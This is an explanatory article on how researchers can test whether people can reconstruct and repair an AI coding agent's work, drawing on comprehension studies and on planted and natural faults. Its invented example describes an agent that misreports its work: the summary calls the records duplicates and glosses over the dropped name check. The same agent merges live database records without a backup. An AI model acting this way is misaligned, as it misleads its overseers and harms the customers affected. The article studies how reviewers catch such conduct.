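# Measuring whether people can reconstruct and repair what an AI agent did

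## What agents leave behind and what reviewers must do with it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or using websites. These actions change things outside the conversation. An agent can alter a file, delete rows from a database or email a stranger. Programmers have adopted agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

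The person who set the agent's task is usually still responsible for the result. That person or a colleague has to review the work and determine what the agent did, whether it was right, and how to fix any mistakes. Whether people can do this is an empirical question, but it is hard to study because reviewing involves several abilities that a person can have separately, and because what reviewers can work out depends a good deal on which record of the work they see.

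### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's coding agent, divides a task into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In practice the phases blend together because the agent runs in a simple loop. The language model processes the request and outputs a tool call, for instance to open a file or run a command. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next tool call. Anthropic tells developers that the loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

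In an invented example, a mail-order company keeps 4,812 customer records in a database, and many customers appear twice. An employee asks an agent: "Remove the duplicate customer records. Where one person has several records, keep the oldest and move the orders to it."

The agent edits three files. One holds the rule that decides when two records belong to the same customer, another the script that merges them, and the last one the tests. The change that matters is in the rule. A *diff*, which is a display of the lines that a change added to or removed from files, shows it like this, with a minus sign for the old line and a plus sign for the new one:

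```diff
 customers/matching.py

 def same_customer(a, b):
-    return a.name == b.name and a.email == b.email
+    return a.email.lower() == b.email.lower()
```

The old rule matched two records if both the name and the email address agreed. The new rule compares only the email address and ignores capitalization.

The agent's work also leaves a *trace*, the step-by-step record of its actions, their results and its comments. (Researchers also use the words "trajectory" and "transcript".) A shortened version:

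```
1  read file   customers/matching.py
2  query       20 customer records
               result: "Jon Park" and "John Park", same email
3  comment     Some names have two spellings. Each customer has
               their own email, so I will match on email alone.
4  edit file   customers/matching.py
5  edit file   customers/merge.py
6  edit file   tests/test_merge.py
7  run         test suite
               result: 14 passed
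8  run         merge.py on the live database
               result: merged 212 records
               ...
               2279 Ben Ruiz into 1041 Ana Ruiz
               ...
```

The *summary* comes last. In it, the agent describes what it did in ordinary language: "I removed 212 duplicate customer records. The old rule missed customers whose names had more than one spelling, so I improved the matching, updated the merge script and added tests. All 14 tests pass."

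The tests pass, but Ana Ruiz and Ben Ruiz are separate customers, a daughter and father who share an email address and live in different cities. Ben's orders are now under Ana's name, and his own record, including his postal address, is gone.

### What each record can and cannot show

A diff shows exactly which lines changed, but only in files. The manual for Git, a widely used program for keeping versions of files, lists the comparisons its diff command can make, and all of them are between files or stored versions of files. A diff therefore doesn't show an email that an agent sent, a payment, or a row that a script deleted from a database. In the customer case, the diff contains the new rule but none of the 212 merges. A careful reader could predict from the rule what would happen if somebody ran the script, but could not tell from the diff that the agent had already run it.

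*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a diff also omits the alternatives the agent discarded, the assumptions it revised, and the failures that led it to add a test. A reviewer needs the trace to see these. The paper divides a trace into the user's request, then repeated rounds of agent messages, tool calls and tool results, then a closing message. It treats messages as evidence of what the agent intended or assumed, and tool results as evidence of what happened when it acted. A reviewer who compares the two can find assumptions that were never tested, such as the one in step 3 above that each customer has their own email.

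One example from this research involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. A coding agent added a new way of converting data and mentioned that the new path would still apply conversion rules that developers had written themselves. The reviewer treated this remark as a claim to check, wrote a short test, and found by running it that the new path skipped those rules. The reviewer was also an AI agent, so the case is not yet evidence about how people would perform.

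Traces have two weaknesses. They are long, and the line about Ben Ruiz is only one of 212 similar lines. They also contain only what the tools returned. If the company's mail system emails the customer after each merge and `merge.py` prints nothing about it, the trace won't show those emails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Reviewers therefore sometimes have to check the database itself.

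The summary is the shortest record and the easiest to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress that the agent writes this closing report itself, whereas the software around it logs each tool call as it happens. In the 5,851 coding sessions they analysed, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A report needn't list every file the agent opened, but it is a problem that the agent chooses what to include. In the customer case, the sentence about the tests is true, the word "duplicate" is false for at least one record, and the decision to ignore names is described only as "improved the matching".

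### Four abilities

*Reconstruction* means stating correctly what the agent changed, in what order, why, and with what effects. *Judgement* means saying whether the work was right, and *location* means pointing to where it went wrong. *Repair* means correcting, undoing or compensating for what the agent did, to bring the work to the state it should be in.

A reviewer of the customer case might reconstruct perfectly what the agent did: it saw one customer under two spellings, dropped names from the matching rule, ran the tests, and then merged 212 records in the live database. The reviewer might still approve the work, because nothing in that account is alarming unless the reviewer also knows, or thinks to ask, whether two customers can share an address. Judging the work requires a standard to compare it with. Here the standard is the fact that family members can share an address, which appears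 in none of the three records.

People can also notice a fault without knowing its cause. When Ben Ruiz calls to ask where his account went, the person who answers can tell at once that something is wrong, without knowing that an agent touched the database. A programmer who hears of the complaint may then spend an afternoon searching the merge script because it moved Ben's orders, even though the script did what was requested and the fault is one line in a different file.

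If the programmer does find that line and restores the old rule, the next run of the script will be safe, but Ben will still have no record. Reverting a diff undoes only changes to files, and most of the harm was elsewhere. Claude Code's undo function is limited in a similar way. Anthropic warns in its documentation that rewinding undoes only edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, not changes it made to files by running shell commands. A full repair here means recovering Ben's record from a backup, returning his orders (including any that arrived since), checking the other 211 merges for more shared addresses, and writing a rule that catches Jon and John Park without joining Ben to Ana. If a parcel has already gone to the wrong city, the company can only compensate for the mistake.

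Some repairs do not even require locating the fault. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would bring Ben back, but it would also erase today's orders and leave the faulty rule in place. Whether that counts as a repair depends on what a study defines as the correct final state.

In one experiment, people failed at different points along this path. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the task attempts, the agent's code contained an error that the available checks did not catch. Participants produced evidence that could expose the error in 35 of these attempts, usually by running a test. In five of those 35, they did not see what the evidence meant. They recognised the error in the other 30 and fixed it in all but four. They fixed two more errors in other ways, which left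 43 unrepaired.

Of the 43 failures, 34 happened before the participant had any revealing evidence, five were failures to interpret it, and four were failures of repair. A study that recorded only the final state of the code would miss these differences. A better test suite might help the first group but would do little for the last. The experiment did not score how well participants could recount what the agent had done, so it does not show how much reconstruction contributes to finding evidence, interpreting it, or repairing the code.

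### Faults, hits and false alarms

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a reviewer's judgement, so they often use a *planted fault*, an error they put into a case on purpose. For example, a researcher could plant the Ruiz merge by adding a father and daughter who share an address to the customer database, then running the faulty rule on it.

A *visible fault* comes with a failed check or another outward sign. A *silent fault* is one that the checks shown to the reviewer do not reveal. Dissanayake and colleagues used both kinds. In one condition the agent's code failed the checks and a comment named the problem, and in another the code was also wrong but passed. The customer fault is silent because the agent based its tests on the same assumption as its rule, and its test data contains no two people with the same address. Adding Ana and Ben to that data would make the same error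 visible. A study has to report both the error and the checks, because whether a fault is silent depends on both.

Two rates measure how well reviewers tell faulty work from correct work. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases that they call faulty, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct cases that they call faulty. If a reviewer sees ten faulty cases and ten correct ones, and rejects eight of the faulty and three of the correct, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Standard formulas combine the two into a single measure of accuracy. The hit rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, but that reviewer's false-alarm rate is also 100%. A study therefore needs correct cases as well as faulty ones, even though the correct ones can feel like wasted time.

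### Why the numbers already at hand will not do

Organisations that use agents tend to have other figures, such as how many tasks succeeded, how satisfied users are, and how many actions someone approved. In the customer case, all of these would look fine because the tests passed, the employee is pleased with the shorter list, and the system has an approval on file.

An agent can do good work for a person who has no idea what it did, so task success doesn't show whether the person understands the work. It also describes little of what the agent did. *What Resolve Rate Hides (2026)*, an analysis of coding-agent traces, concludes that success or failure does not explain the process behind a run, and that successful runs still differ in how much failed work they contain.

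Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people understand an agent's work. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 study in which 20 students solved programming tasks both with an agent and with a copilot, a tool that suggests code and leaves the person to run it. The share of correct tasks rose from 25% with the copilot to 60% with the agent. Satisfaction showed no clear difference between the tools, and 55% of the students said they understood the copilot's output better. The study was small, its participants were new to agents, and it measured understanding only by the students' own opinion, on which the preference for the copilot fell just short of statistical significance. It therefore doesn't establish that agents reduce understanding. But success rose by 35 percentage points with no sign that understanding rose too, so task success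 shouldn't be used as a measure of understanding.

A recorded approval shows that somebody gave permission, but not whether they studied what they approved. Among the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, half agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Even among developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or accessing outside services, without close review. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible. However, complacency, the tendency to check a system less once it has usually been right, gives a reason to expect more unstudied approvals over time.

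Counting corrections instead of approvals has a related problem, because the count leaves out faults that reviewers miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when a user silently accepts a false claim of completion, or discovers the defect only later, the case may never appear in records of how developers corrected their agents. A low count of corrections could therefore mean either that the agent was careful or that the reviewer was inattentive.

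## Writing questions that test reconstruction

Approvals and corrections don't show what a reviewer knows about an agent's work, so researchers have to ask the reviewer questions. Researchers in program comprehension, the study of how programmers understand code, have set such questions since the 1970s. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four methods: asking people for information about a program, for opinions based on it, for ratings of how well they think they understand it, or for edits to it. Opinions and ratings can't be marked right or wrong, so a test of reconstruction has to use information and edits.

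### Six kinds of question

Recall questions test whether a person remembers what is in the code. In the customer-records example, one might be whether `matching.py` contains a function called `same_customer`. A person can remember that name without knowing what the function does, and someone who understands the program well may forget it. But recall depends heavily on who wrote the code. In the experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of participants who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own submission right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had AI help. At a later test, 4% of the group without AI and 41% of the group with AI help could not recall any line.

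Another method is to have people work out by hand what code does with a particular input. (Programmers call this tracing, which is unrelated to the trace an agent leaves.) For example, an evaluator could ask whether the new matching rule would join two records if one has the email address in capitals. A correct answer shows that the person can follow the code line by line, but not that they know why the rule exists.

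A question about the purpose of a piece of code tests whether the person can connect the code to the task, but names and comments often reveal the answer. A person can guess from the name `same_customer` that the function decides whether two records belong to the same customer, without reading its body.

Researchers can also ask what would happen if the program were changed, for instance if somebody deleted `.lower()` from the rule. To answer, a person needs some idea of how the parts of the program depend on each other, unless the change would have the same effect in any program. In that case, general knowledge is enough.

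In debugging tasks, people look for errors, which are often planted. Someone who remembers the original text can pass the task by spotting what looks different. Extension tasks, in which people add a feature, come closest to real work, but their results are hard to interpret because a person may succeed thanks to tidy code or a capable tool.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one small Java program alone, produce another with an AI chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then put small errors into all three programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the chatbot code, and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. In the unseen code, 13% of the places they marked as errors were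 not errors, against about 3% in the other two programs. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot code. Part of their advantage with their own code was therefore memory of the text, which a reviewer of an agent's work does not have.

### Questions about a person's own code

Oertel and colleagues reviewed a survey of 95 earlier comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves. Researchers probably saw little need, since they assumed that people understand the code they write. That assumption doesn't hold when an agent writes the code, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in that case.

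The researchers gave computer science students at two US colleges up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student one of two tools. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so the student still had to write or adapt the code. The analysis covers 54 students and excludes five others who failed attention checks.

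The researchers did not tell the students that questions would follow. This matters because people study differently when they expect a test. Oertel and colleagues also hid their purpose. In experiments they cite, handing mental work to a tool weakened later memory, but hardly at all when people expected a memory test.

Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, except for snippets shown in some questions. In three questions, the student picked the names that occurred in the code from a list. In three more, the student chose which of two functionally equivalent snippets was in the code. Another three were about the purpose of a snippet, and the last three were about what would happen if a snippet changed. The table gives the average scores and Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Researchers conventionally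 call a *d* of 0.8 large.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if it changed like this? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four rows, the agent group averaged roughly 67% and the chatbot group 84%. The gap is widest for recognising one's own snippets, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This gap matters least for oversight, because people who typed a line will recognise their own habits in it, and a reviewer rarely needs to know which of two equivalent lines is in the file. The gap on questions about purpose is more worrying. Agent users were wrong more than a third of the time about what a main part of their own program was for.

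There was no gap on questions about the effect of changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved even though they did not know the code. At least one question does seem to have been too easy. Participants saw a page element, read that its identifier had changed while the script still looked for the old one, and had to predict what would happen. Anyone who knows how web pages work can answer that the element would never update.

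The wording of multiple-choice questions can also reveal the answers, especially when a language model has written the wrong options. To check for this, the researchers had two students answer 12 recall questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not reveal much, although two people are too few to rule out a mild hint. The effect of code length is harder to rule out. The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for the chatbot group, partly because the agent users had finished more of the task, so they had more to remember. Their more complete games do not seem to explain the difference between the groups, since it remained after the researchers accounted for the quality of the first submission.

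Within the agent group, comprehension correlated with how students reviewed edits. The six who at some point let edits through automatically by typing their next request averaged 62%. The 20 who accepted all changes with one button averaged 66%, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. (A student could do more than one of these.) The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a background quiz. The correlation held when the researchers controlled for that quiz, but the students chose how to review, so the result does not establish that requiring people to accept each file separately would improve their comprehension.

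For the last part, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now had only the snippet chatbot, and the two groups' scores hardly differed. In the researchers' statistical model, two effects nearly cancel. The agent users started from more complete code, which raised their extension scores by about 18 percentage points, but they understood it less, which lowered their scores by about 20. This split is an estimate, because the researchers did not assign understanding at random. Still, it shows that an extension score mixes what the person knows with how good the starting code is. Researchers who want to measure comprehension should give everyone the same code to extend.

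*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports a second experiment on people's own code. The 69 participants (47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers) did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. After each task, they had twenty minutes to answer questions about the code they had just written. Many readers learned of the study from a 2026 newsletter article, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, which presented the twenty minutes as a delay, reporting that developers "struggled to explain code they had written twenty minutes earlier".

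The median share of right answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The newsletter article is right that AI nearly halved the odds of a right answer, but odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When most answers are right, the odds can fall a lot while the probability falls only a little. Here the probability fell by about six percentage points, so "struggled" is too strong for the group as a whole. It better fits the task of writing a set of tests from scratch, where AI helped most with the work and the median score fell from 100% to 67%. Among the professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to count as a finding.

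Participants in this study could look at their code while they answered, which may be one reason the gap is smaller than the one Balepur and colleagues found. During the questions, they switched between files an average of 87 times after working with AI, compared with 34 times after working alone. They may have been looking up what they did not know. Leaving the records open is usually right for a study of reviewers, because people review with the records in front of them. Closed-book questions measure what people would still know without the records, such as when a customer calls the next day.

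### Three things that studies measure

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) often comes up in this context, although it measured how well people understood a programming library rather than whether they could reconstruct an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points, which covered seven of the library's concepts through debugging, reading code and explaining principles. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that syntax slips would not count, and registered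 their marking scheme before the experiment began.

The paper reports that the AI group scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. Secondary accounts give different scores. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives averages of 50% and 67% in the text of its article but about 50% and 65% in the chart. The blog Engineer's Codex gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. All of them report the same *d*, so it is the safest figure to quote.

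The test was about the library, although The Next Web's *Never-skilling* called it a quiz about code that the developers "had written minutes earlier". An engineer could fail it while knowing exactly what the submitted code did, or pass it after forgetting the code. It measured whether people had learned a skill, and the evidence on how AI affects such learning is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while learning did better on a later test, and some of the gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had AI help did worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

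Balepur and colleagues, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, and Oertel and colleagues instead measured how well people understood their own code. Oertel and colleagues used the two programs that their participants had produced. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested a related case, in which people used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to change an existing code base. It found that they performed better but understood the code base no better in any category of question.

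Reviewers often have to reconstruct work they never watched, when a colleague set the task or the agent ran overnight. The closest test of this is the unseen program in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) also had developers take over unfamiliar code, which other people had written with or without AI, but they measured how easy the code was to develop further. Participants in both experiments received finished code. None of these studies gave people the record of an agent's run and asked what the agent had done to data, in what order, or with what consequences elsewhere. Balepur's agent users are an intermediate case, since they had written the requests and could have read every diff. They were often wrong about the purpose of their own code, so reviewers who arrive later are unlikely to do better without effort, but nobody has measured how the two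 groups compare.

### Six questions on the customer records

A question set for an agent's run has to cover more than code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, scores developers' accounts of how the work went separately from their explanations of the code, and checks those explanations against the code they committed. The two scores are worth keeping separate because a reviewer can give a coherent account of a run and still be wrong about its result.

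The table below applies this to the customer-records case. Suppose researchers have built a copy of the company, including a mail system that sends a notice after every merge. These notices don't appear in the trace. The researchers tell reviewers that the database held 4,812 records at the start. The table shows the answers of an invented reviewer who has the diff, the trace and the summary, but doesn't read the trace. Each question is worth two marks.

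| Topic | Question | Full answer | Reviewer's answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Which files did the agent change, and which change decides who gets merged? | `matching.py`, `merge.py` and `test_merge.py`; the new rule in `matching.py` | "All three. The rule in `matching.py`." | 2 |
| Data | How many customer records are there now, and where are the orders from the records that are gone? | 4,600; under the oldest record with the same email address | "4,600. Under the customer's oldest record." | 1 |
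| Order | What did the agent do between running the tests and merging records in the live database? | Nothing | "It made a backup." | 0 |
| Reason | What reason did the agent give for no longer comparing names, and what did it take for granted? | Some names have two spellings; each customer has their own email address | "Names had more than one spelling." | 1 |
| Side effects | Did the run cause anything outside the files and the customer database? If you can't tell, where would you look? | The records do not show it; the mail system's log would | "No." | 0 |
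| Counterfactual | If the new rule had still compared names as well, what would have happened to Jon and John Park, and to Ana and Ben Ruiz? | Both pairs would have stayed separate | "Both pairs would still be separate." | 2 |

This reviewer scored 6 out of 12. A researcher can learn very little from that total, and more from the marks for each question. The reviewer did well on questions that could be answered from the diff or the summary, but got no marks on those about order or side effects.

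The marking scheme has to be written before anybody answers, as the question about the orders shows. The script moved orders to the oldest record with the same email address, so Ben's orders went to Ana's record. The answer "the customer's oldest record" sounds right, but it describes what the employee asked for rather than what the script did. A marker who hasn't decided in advance whether that answer earns the second mark will award it inconsistently.

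For the question about order, asking reviewers what happened between the tests and the merge works better than having them arrange a list of four steps. Many people would expect a backup or a trial run there, and only the trace shows that there was none. With the list, anyone would guess the order as looking, editing, testing and running.

The question about reasons is limited to the reason the agent *gave*, because a marker can check the answer against the agent's comment in the trace. No reviewer can tell from the trace whether that comment describes what really led the model to drop the names. The question's wording also reveals that the agent took something for granted. A stricter version would leave out that half of the question and give the second mark only to people who raise the assumption themselves.

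For the question about side effects, the researchers know from the mail log that the system sent 212 notices, but the reviewer could not know this. Full marks therefore go to a reviewer who recognises what the records can't show and knows where to look next. A flat "no" earns no marks, even in a version of the case where no mail went out, because the reviewer had no evidence for it.

The counterfactual is about the code because researchers can check the answer by running the altered rule on a copy of the database. They can't do this for a question about what the agent would have done if its sample of 20 records had included Ana and Ben, because an agent may act differently on two attempts at the same task. A weakness of the code question is that the reviewer got full marks by reading the rule, without having noticed that the agent had merged Ana and Ben. The question also names them, so it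 may alert a reviewer who had suspected nothing. It should therefore come last, after the reviewer has said whether the work was right, and the reviewer should not be able to go back and change earlier answers.

Before using such a set of questions, researchers can extend the guessing check from Balepur and colleagues. People who have seen none of the records should do badly. People who have seen only the summary will get some questions right, and correct answers to those questions aren't evidence that a reviewer read anything else. An expert with access to everything, including the mail log, should get nearly full marks. If the expert gets a question wrong, the question or its answer key probably needs rewriting.

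### Language models as question writers and markers

When every participant produces different code, each of them needs different questions, written within minutes. Martin-Lopez and colleagues considered interviews, but calculated that two interviewers would have needed four hours for their largest group of 24. They had OpenAI's o1 model write the questions instead. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions it produced, for example because a keyword search would find the answer or because the task had dictated the choice in question. Two of the researchers also rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing which came from AI-assisted work, and found no significant difference between those and the rest.

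Balepur and colleagues left less to the model. For the questions about purpose and change, they wrote templates with fixed answers and had GPT-5.2 fill in the names and snippets from each student's code. When they checked a sample, all the answers were correct, though in about 4% of the chatbot group's questions the model had picked a different function from the one intended. Templates make scores easier to compare between people. Freely written questions can address whatever is unusual about a piece of work, but they may be easier for some participants than for others. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suspect this happened with some of their bachelor's students, whose tasks left few design choices to ask about.

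Studies of reviewers can avoid much of this trouble because every participant can look at the same run. Researchers can then write one set of questions per case by hand, and need a model only if they want many cases. A model that derives the answer key from the trace may copy the agent's mistake and record that the agent removed 212 duplicates, a risk that did not arise with questions about code. The key should come from comparing the database before and after the run, and from the logs of any other system the agent could affect.

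There is less evidence on using a model for marking. Martin-Lopez and colleagues marked all the written answers themselves, as right or wrong, without knowing whether the participant had used AI. One person marked each answer and another checked it, and they disagreed on only seven. Balepur and colleagues used a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but to judge the students' websites against 15 rules. On a test of 20 websites, its judgements agreed almost perfectly with those of one of the researchers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Whether a game ends when a player fills a row is clearer than whether the answer "the customer's oldest record" deserves a mark. Researchers who want a model to mark explanations should have people mark a sample blind, include plausible near misses of this kind in the sample, and report the agreement between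 the model and the human markers separately for each question.

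## Building test cases with known answers

Researchers need to know what the agent did before they can grade a reviewer's account of a run. Grading the reviewer's verdict also requires knowing whether the work was correct, which is harder to establish. A log can show that a script merged 212 records, but somebody has to decide which of those merges were mistakes.

### Natural and planted faults

Researchers can collect errors that agents made on their own, or plant errors themselves. Natural errors are realistic by definition, and the agent's comments and summary fit them because the same mistake shaped those too. But natural errors take a lot of work to collect. If an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, researchers need about 400 runs to find 20 faulty ones, and an expert has to check all 400. A run with a natural error may also contain a second error that the expert missed.

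Software benchmarks supply test cases with less effort. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether an agent's change solves the problem. Another group later wrote stricter tests for the same reports. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 agent-written changes that pass the original tests. The stricter tests reject 2,682 of them (18.6%). These rejected changes are naturally occurring faults, and they are silent to a reviewer who sees only the original tests.

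Researchers who plant a fault know where the error is. They can also put the same kind of error into several tasks and compare each faulty version with a correct one that is otherwise identical. The simplest method is to alter a line in a correct change. But if a researcher does this after the agent has finished, the trace still shows the agent writing the correct line, and the summary still describes the correct behaviour. A reviewer could then catch the fault through a mismatch that would not exist in a real case.

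Researchers can avoid this by changing the agent's surroundings instead of its output. In the customer case, they would add Ana and Ben Ruiz to the database before the run and leave the request unchanged. If the agent then matches on email alone, its rule, tests and summary all rest on the same false assumption. The agent may get it right, so this method can take several runs. Runs where it does can serve as correct cases for the same task.

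A study needs those correct cases to measure false alarms, and review comments can prompt changes even to correct work. In *Fixed or Deleted? (2026)*, researchers gave two AI models 24 defective and five clean pull requests (proposed changes to a project), along with comments from GitHub Copilot's code review. On the clean ones, both models made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Nobody has shown that people would do the same, but a person asked to look for faults has a similar reason to find some. The correct cases should also come from the same pool as the faulty ones. If correct runs are short and tidy while faulty ones are full of failed commands, reviewers can score well by rejecting whatever looks messy.

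### Injected bugs in a programming course

The largest comparison of natural and planted faults comes from an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 917 students who got code from a chatbot by describing small tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in an array.

The platform ran hidden tests on all the code before students saw it. If the code failed, the student received it with its natural bug unchanged. If it passed, the platform had the same model write five faulty variants and gave the student the first one that compiled and failed the tests. In the few cases where none did, the student got the correct code. Instructors had warned the students that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the platform did not reveal which bugs were deliberate. The table shows what students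 did when the first code they received had a bug.

| First response to the bug | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 68% | 45% |
| Sent the chatbot a new prompt | 31% | 52% |
| Succeeded with that response | 90% | 51% |
| Median size of an edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

(A new prompt counted as a success if the chatbot's next code passed the tests before the software put another bug into it.)

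Pădurean and colleagues do not conclude that injected bugs are inherently easier. The software injected a bug only when the chatbot had already produced correct code, which usually means the student had described the task well. Task difficulty also differed between the two kinds of bug. In binary addition, the task students solved least often, 93% of the first replies contained a natural bug and fewer than 4% contained an injected one. But the gap in success also appeared within each of the other four tasks, so the mix of tasks can't explain all of it.

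The examples suggest another reason. One injected bug changed `count++` to `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative number twice. To fix it, the student only had to undo a small change to working code. Natural bugs more often came from a mismatch between the task and the student's description of it, and students often responded by adding missing details. An experiment that used only small slips like the injected one would therefore probably overestimate how often people can repair an agent's own errors.

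It is less clear whether a study that relies on planted faults would also report a higher hit rate. The platform showed students the failed tests for both kinds of bug, so nobody had to discover that something was wrong. Without the tests, a changed digit might be harder to notice than a program that does the wrong task. Such a study should include some natural faults and report the two sets of results separately.

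### Choosing faults that resemble real ones

Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to create, such as a flipped comparison or a loop that runs one step too far. A taxonomy of real errors helps them see what they have left out. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) builds one from 72 studies. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, labels every defect by category, impact and severity, and counts how often the labels occur together. These joint counts are useful for designing a study, because if all the severe faults in a test set were misread requirements and all the minor ones were problems between systems, researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers had responded to the severity or to the type.

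A taxonomy of errors may not show which ones reviewers meet at work, but researchers can ask developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since people began writing code with AI. For code that reimplements something already in the project, 39% said it had become more common and 26% said less common. Opinions were evenly split on code that breaks a project's conventions. These answers are impressions rather than counts, but they support giving subtle errors and duplicated functions priority over broken conventions when planting errors in test cases.

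The table applies this to the customer case. In each row, researchers change the agent's surroundings and let it make the mistake.

| Fault | Kind of error | How to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| The script merges Ben Ruiz into Ana Ruiz | False assumption about the data | Add two customers who share an email address |
| The script keeps the wrong record for some customers | Missed requirement | Give the database two date columns with similar names, only one of which holds the date of creation |
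| Invoices still refer to deleted records | Problem between systems | Keep invoices in a second database that the request does not mention |
| The agent's new function for cleaning up email addresses works differently from the company's own | Duplicated function | Put the existing function in a folder that the agent has little reason to open |

The best way to decide how many faults of each type to plant is to sample errors from the agent under study. Researchers could sort 50 of its real failures into categories and plant faults in roughly the same proportions. They will need to add some categories, because taxonomies of code errors leave out errors in an agent's actions, such as running a merge on a live database without a backup.

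### Errors in the standard itself

Automatic tests are the easiest standard of correctness to apply, but they miss a lot. In August 2025, a *Research Update* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared them with full review. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the project developers' own tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes in full and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without further work.

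Four of the 15 had passed every test. One of them still had a fault in its core function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four. The model is old and the sample is tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But a reviewer who rejected all four would have been right under a standard that includes tests and documentation, and wrong about three of them under one that covers only the core function, so a study has to state which standard it uses.

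Full review by experts also produces errors, which METR measured in a study published in March 2026. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The projects had merged all 47 human-written changes months or years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

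METR used this figure to adjust its results. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR divided by 68% and reported 50%. After the adjustment, it still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. This method works for averages, but an answer key needs a verdict on every case, and the adjustment can't identify which individual rejections were mistakes.

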